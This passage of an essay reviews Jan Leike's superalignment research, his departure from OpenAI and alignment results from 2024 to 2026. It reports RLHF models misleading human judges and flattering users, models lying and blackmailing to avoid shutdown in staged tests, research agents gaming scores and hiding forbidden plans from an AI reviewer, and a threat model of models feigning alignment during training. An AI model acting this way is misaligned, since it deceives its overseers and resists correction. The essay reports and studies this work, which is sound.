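The confidence method rewards the student for being sure of its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. It worked very well on most language benchmarks but slightly worsened results for smaller students. In the intermediate-model method, the smallest model trains a somewhat larger one, which labels data for the next, much as Leike hoped to use each generation of AI to help align the next. This clearly helped in chess, but in early tests it helped only a little on the language benchmarks and not at all on the ChatGPT preferences.

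The preference task matters most for Leike's argument because it is the task the reward model performs in RLHF. With the scores from the example above, a PGR of 10% would mean that a model capable of 90% accuracy reached 63%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. This gives some experimental support to what Leike had argued with a diagram at Stanford, although the weak supervisors were small models, not people.

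The results may also overstate how well the method would work on future models. Those models will probably be excellent at predicting what people would say, which may make human mistakes easier for them to copy than a small model's mistakes were for these students. The students had also been trained on a lot of human text about the kinds of tasks in the tests, while superhuman skills may have no such examples in the training data and be harder to draw out. Burns and colleagues pointed out both problems. They also left out the reinforcement learning step, which can exploit a reward model's mistakes.

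### A harder test for critique models

Leike's other main result from this period appeared after he had left OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note that he did his part of the work while still there. The 2022 critique study had used summaries, while this one used code that ChatGPT had written for realistic requests. The researchers also trained the critique model, CriticGPT, with RLHF, which had not been tried in the earlier study.

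Contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert subtle bugs and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing critique model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked three model-written critiques along with their own description, and these rankings served as the human feedback for RLHF. Critique models trained without these planted bugs, only on unaltered code, did much worse.

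On other code with planted bugs, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than human reviewers did. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred the model-written critiques 63% of the time. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, though a person had already caught each of those bugs, so they tended to be easier for people to find. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely outperform the models.

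CriticGPT also reported nonexistent and trivial problems much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. Critiques with more claims caught more real bugs but included more false ones, and the researchers didn't know what balance would be best for training.

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Their reviews were much more thorough than those of people working alone. They contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, but more than those of unaided people. At Stanford, Leike had played down the problem of bad critiques because people can discard them. The contractors deleted many of the model's comments, but apparently not all the bad ones.

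The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer and the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second contractors rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticized.

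This test was more realistic than the one with summaries, but still limited. The code samples were short, and the researchers did not look at complex bugs spread over many lines. They also didn't train a new model on the improved feedback, so they did not test whether better critiques lead to better-behaved models. A critique model with consistent biases could even make the training worse.

### Why Leike left

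In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever's vote, but Altman returned after the staff rebelled. According to sources cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Sutskever never came back to work and played no further part in running Superalignment.

On Tuesday 14 May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike then posted only "I resigned" (Fortune, 2024).

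Leike gave his reasons that Friday in a series of posts, which thezvi's *OpenAI: Exodus* reprinted in full. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment. He said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" in recent months. He also wrote that over the past years "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat ...".

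These reasons all concern the company's priorities and resources rather than the technical plan. Leike listed InstructGPT, scalable oversight, automated interpretability and weak-to-strong generalization among his team's achievements and said more exciting work was coming. He wrote that he wasn't sure OpenAI was on course to solve these problems, but he blamed how little effort the company was putting into them.

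Altman replied that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do" and that the company was committed to doing it, the Milwaukee Independent reported. The next day he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, posted a longer reply, citing the company's record of warning about AI's risks and calling for international governance. They wrote that its safety work had to keep up with "the stakes of each new model" and promised rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and safety research on different timescales, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

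### The missing compute

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of compute, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Five of them said the problem got worse after the fight over Altman's job, when the team lost Sutskever's influence. Another source said the team had the problem from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources were anonymous, partly because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said the company had never done so and was changing the agreements.

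It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained how to count the 20%, which could have been split equally over four years or provided almost entirely in the fourth. Leike had also told Wiblin in 2023 that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, so work elsewhere in the company might have counted. But he had been "pretty confident" then that his team would get more than 20% if it had a good plan. By his account and that of Kahn's sources, the team struggled to get even a much smaller amount.

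OpenAI dissolved the team within days of the resignations, just over ten months into its four-year project. It moved the roughly 25 remaining members to other parts of the company. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

Many of its researchers left too. OpenAI had fired two of the weak-to-strong study's authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April over alleged leaks. Fortune (2024) reported that Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had also left by late August. Including Leike and Sutskever, seven of the study's twelve authors had then gone.

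On 28 May Leike announced that he had joined Anthropic, a rival AI company whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had worked with him on the 2017 study of human feedback. He wrote that he wanted "to continue the superalignment mission", according to Fortune (2024). His new team would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research, which were the main parts of the superalignment plan at OpenAI.

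## Leike at Anthropic: how the lecture's claims have held up

Less than two months after announcing his move, Leike gave a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), that stated the lecture's problem more simply. Someone has to answer a yes-or-no question without an answer key, such as whether a statement is true or whether anyone was harmed during a long series of actions by an AI agent. In 2024 companies could still pay people to answer most such questions. Leike wanted to know how to get a model's best answer once that stopped working, which he called eliciting its full capabilities.

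Leike also claimed that solving elicitation would largely solve deception, and he invited the audience to dispute this. Companies use models to score other models' answers in training and to monitor those models afterwards. If a monitor uses all its abilities, and detecting bad behavior is easier than producing it, an agent of similar size shouldn't get away with much. This argument depends on applying the lecture's principle that evaluation is easier than generation to AI evaluators. Leike also argued that a model that puts all its abilities into its task has none left for plotting, though he conceded that it might wait and turn on people only in rare cases.

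It is unclear whether Leike still led Anthropic's alignment research in late 2026. Early that year, Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* described him as leading the Alignment Science team and Evan Hubinger as leading alignment stress-testing. In September, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Hubinger as leading alignment science, but Ali (2026) still gave his title as head of stress-testing.

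### Telling evaluators what they want to hear

Leike had predicted that RLHF would teach models to tell people what they want to hear once people could no longer judge the answers. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had a few minutes to judge either a model's answers to questions about long passages or programs that a model had written. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 points on the programs.

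Although nobody had trained the models to mislead, they learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs that passed people's simple tests. The experiment put people past Leike's crossing point by giving them little time, not by using a superhuman model, so it supports his mechanism but can't show when ordinary evaluators will reach that point.

A similar problem reached ChatGPT's users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was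 slightly off, but the standard evaluations and a trial with users looked good, so OpenAI released the update.

Leike warned at Stanford against training on whatever users type in, and training on their ratings carries some of the same risk. In this failure, quick ratings of single answers didn't capture what people thought of the model's behavior overall. The crossing lines in Leike's diagram don't explain it, because people recognized the flattery within days, so the task wasn't too hard for them to judge.

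Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, can also be hard to remove. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train it out of a two-billion-parameter model. In two runs with the complete system, the agents closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Each figure comes from one run on a small model, so larger commercial models may respond differently.

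### Is evaluation still easier than generation?

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time. (3-SAT is the logic puzzle that Saunders and colleagues had used in their critique study.) OpenAI's refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and an internal model had found the core algorithm without human input. When a proof is written in Lean, people only have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because the program checks the rest, however hard the proof was to find.

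Physics calculations are harder to check. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 final answers right, but several first counted as wrong because the human solutions contained errors, which the model found.

Neither result tested Leike's principle, so the comparison is only an inference. It suggests that evaluation stays easy when a program can check every step, but can fail when it depends on an expert's answer, even in a field as exact as theoretical physics. Training a model on those faulty solutions would have penalized correct work. However, the model found the errors, much as Leike hoped AI would help people find bugs in code.

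### Does AI help people judge better?

CriticGPT, the critique model from Leike's time at OpenAI, caught many bugs that people missed, but that doesn't establish that people judge code better when they use it. In his 2024 talk, Leike described an experiment in which people judged whether a program was correct without running it or writing tests. Those who saw CriticGPT's critiques did better on average, but the difference was small enough to be noise. Leike called the result "a resounding 'maybe'" and hoped that a stronger model would give a clearer one.

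He was more encouraged by an experiment on making answers easier to check. One model tried to solve grade-school math problems correctly and convince a small verifier model, while another tried to get wrong solutions past it. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge each solution also became faster and more accurate. When the researchers trained a model only to get correct answers, people's accuracy fell.

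This supports Leike's concern that better answers can be harder to judge, and suggests that training can counteract this problem. However, the model solved far fewer problems than it could have with ordinary training. Leike thought it might help to let the model think by itself first and then write a readable solution, but his team had not tried this.

By January 2026, when Leike published the essay *Alignment is not solved*, AI was doing much more of the evaluation. Anthropic's best overall measure of alignment was automated auditing. In this method, an AI agent receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web or a model that faces shutdown unless it harms people. The agent talks to the model under test and tries to make it misbehave, and a separate judge model scores the exchange. Leike called the method very imperfect but useful for deciding what to fix.

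Leike had been "pretty nervous" earlier in 2025. Companies had greatly increased the amount of reinforcement learning in training, and some of the resulting models cheated on coding tests, lied, or blackmailed people in staged scenarios to avoid a shutdown. But on automated audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September, was much better aligned than the models the company had released in May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Fairly simple additions to the training data had reduced blackmail and similar behavior to almost zero in Anthropic's tests.

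One objection is that models may behave well because they recognize a test. Anthropic estimated how much this mattered by examining the network's internals. It also found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the final model was less aware and less misaligned. Leike concluded that test awareness had some effect but explained little of the improvement. He said he could not speak for other companies' models.

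The essay was much less optimistic about the problem that the lecture's second half was meant to solve. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight for hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear, checkable answer, and made little progress. They didn't know why, but their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for didn't benefit from reasoning, so their techniques gave little advantage. Leike wrote that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, improving a model will be like trying to raise its score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust.

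Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped. He also expected many things to break down once models are far beyond human ability. AI help has become very useful for work that people could in principle check themselves, such as reading thousands of transcripts, but there is still little evidence that it works on tasks they couldn't check.

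### Automating alignment research

Leike nevertheless thought the automated alignment researcher was "in sight". In *Alignment is not solved*, he reported that Claude wrote almost all of his team's research code, ran standard experiments mostly by itself and read most of the transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff rather than lose their AI assistants. This benefit is large but much smaller than the hundredfold or thousandfold gains Leike had imagined in 2023.

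Later in 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gave more direct evidence on whether language models could help to align themselves. AI agents worked on weak-to-strong generalization, and Anthropic reported that they outperformed human researchers. Chen and colleagues then turned to ten measurable alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals). Jiaxin Wen had led the 2024 study of misleading answers, and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had worked with Leike on weak-to-strong generalization.

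For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours. The agents saw each other's results but not the test questions. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, calculated like the performance gap recovered in the weak-to-strong study.

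The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}=40\%$. If it makes no progress on the second, the mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only the easiest score.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the best AI method did better on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea.

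The comparison favored the agents, which could test about 150 methods per failure and learn from the results, while the people could not revise their ideas after seeing how they scored. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the winning method look better than it is. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but the best AI method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues interpret the results as support for a division of labor in which AI finds promising methods and people refine them, but starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results.

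The methods may also have made the models less useful. The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on three tests of general ability, but the tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in half the cases. Anthropic's statement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

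Another experiment came closer to Leike's plan of using each generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used the same kind of audit to choose its data, so the score may overstate how well the Opus model would behave elsewhere.

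Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, though never in a winning method. Most often, an agent reran the same method to try to get a lucky score. In eight cases, agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI model that reviewed their proposals. Leike had predicted this behavior at Stanford, though here it was directed at an AI evaluator. The researchers caught it partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing in their reasoning, which more capable models may not do.

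Benchmarks made this research possible because they replaced human judgment. Agents could make hundreds of attempts, and nobody had to decide whether an idea was good before trying it. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls problems that can be scored this way "number-go-up" tasks. People still have to choose which numbers matter. Some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, and there are no benchmarks for failures that nobody has noticed.

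In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike answered that much alignment research is already measurable. For example, researchers can score work on weak-to-strong generalization by how much of the performance gap a method recovers. But calculating that gap requires correct labels, so the score works only on tasks with known answers. Researchers then have to judge whether the method will carry over to other tasks, which is itself a fuzzy task. Leike acknowledged that research taste might be hard to automate. He suggested letting models try many ideas, even unpromising ones, and having them replicate the most interesting results.

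A reader objected in the comments that replication is less reassuring when the same model does all the work. Human scientists correct each other partly because they make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may share a blind spot. The reader added that even routine coding involves many small judgments, such as which results to plot, so people can't simply check the fuzzy parts separately. Using models from different companies might help, but many learn from similar data.

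### Hubinger's and Christiano's doubts

Hubinger agreed with much of Leike's assessment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, written in late 2025, he called current models "pretty well aligned" and considered automating alignment research a very good plan. But he thought researchers had encountered only the easy versions of alignment problems. People could still check what models did, and the misaligned models they had found were bad at hiding their misalignment.

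Hubinger was worried about training AI to pursue goals in the world over long periods, for example by running a business. Such training rewards a model for gaining resources and influence, and might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20% to 25%, and nearly two years later it was still the threat that concerned him most.

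This challenges Leike's estimate at Stanford that getting the training signal right would be about 90% of the effort. If a model already behaves well for the wrong reasons, a signal based on its behavior has nothing to correct. According to Hubinger, no company had yet done enough of this kind of training to find out who was right.

Hubinger also doubted that AI would take over the hard research in time. He thought people might reach the hard problems while research still needs a lot of human work, and might have to solve some of those problems before they can trust the automated researcher. Leike expected people to be able to check a human-level AI researcher's work, because alignment research is their own field. Hubinger replied, in effect, that people will be poor judges of work on the hard problems unless they have worked on those problems themselves.

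By September 2026 Hubinger sounded more pessimistic. After an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc reported.

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 study of human feedback that Leike worked on, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit the same week. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He pointed out that companies train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was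 more than theoretical.

Christiano also expected automated research to speed up AI itself. He thought algorithms could improve more within six months of full automation than they had in nearly a decade. Leike's plan depends on a gradual transition, with people adjusting their safeguards from one model to the next, and he had warned in January that rapid self-improvement might leave little time for this. According to the interview summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and hoped that AI systems would find the solution while they were rapidly improving. This is close to Leike's plan, but Christiano was much less confident that it would work.

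### Interpretability

In 2023 Leike thought interpretability was useful but "not sufficient" for alignment, and perhaps not necessary. Hubinger made a stronger case for it in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He argued that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it isn't clear that it gets better at doing so without thinking about the test. Interpretability might therefore still work when the model's behavior is no longer informative. Leike's evidence from 2025 relied partly on interpretability methods, which Anthropic had used to estimate how much test awareness affected its audits.

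Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) gives some support to both views. Anthropic's interpretability team stopped making full explanations of neural networks its main focus because they had proved difficult, and turned to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had more success translating a network's internal activity into text, and Anthropic was already running monitors based on such tools in production. But Lindsey wrote that the tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. So far, Leike has been right that interpretability would not be sufficient. Whether it is necessary depends on how long people can keep learning what they need to know from a model's behavior.
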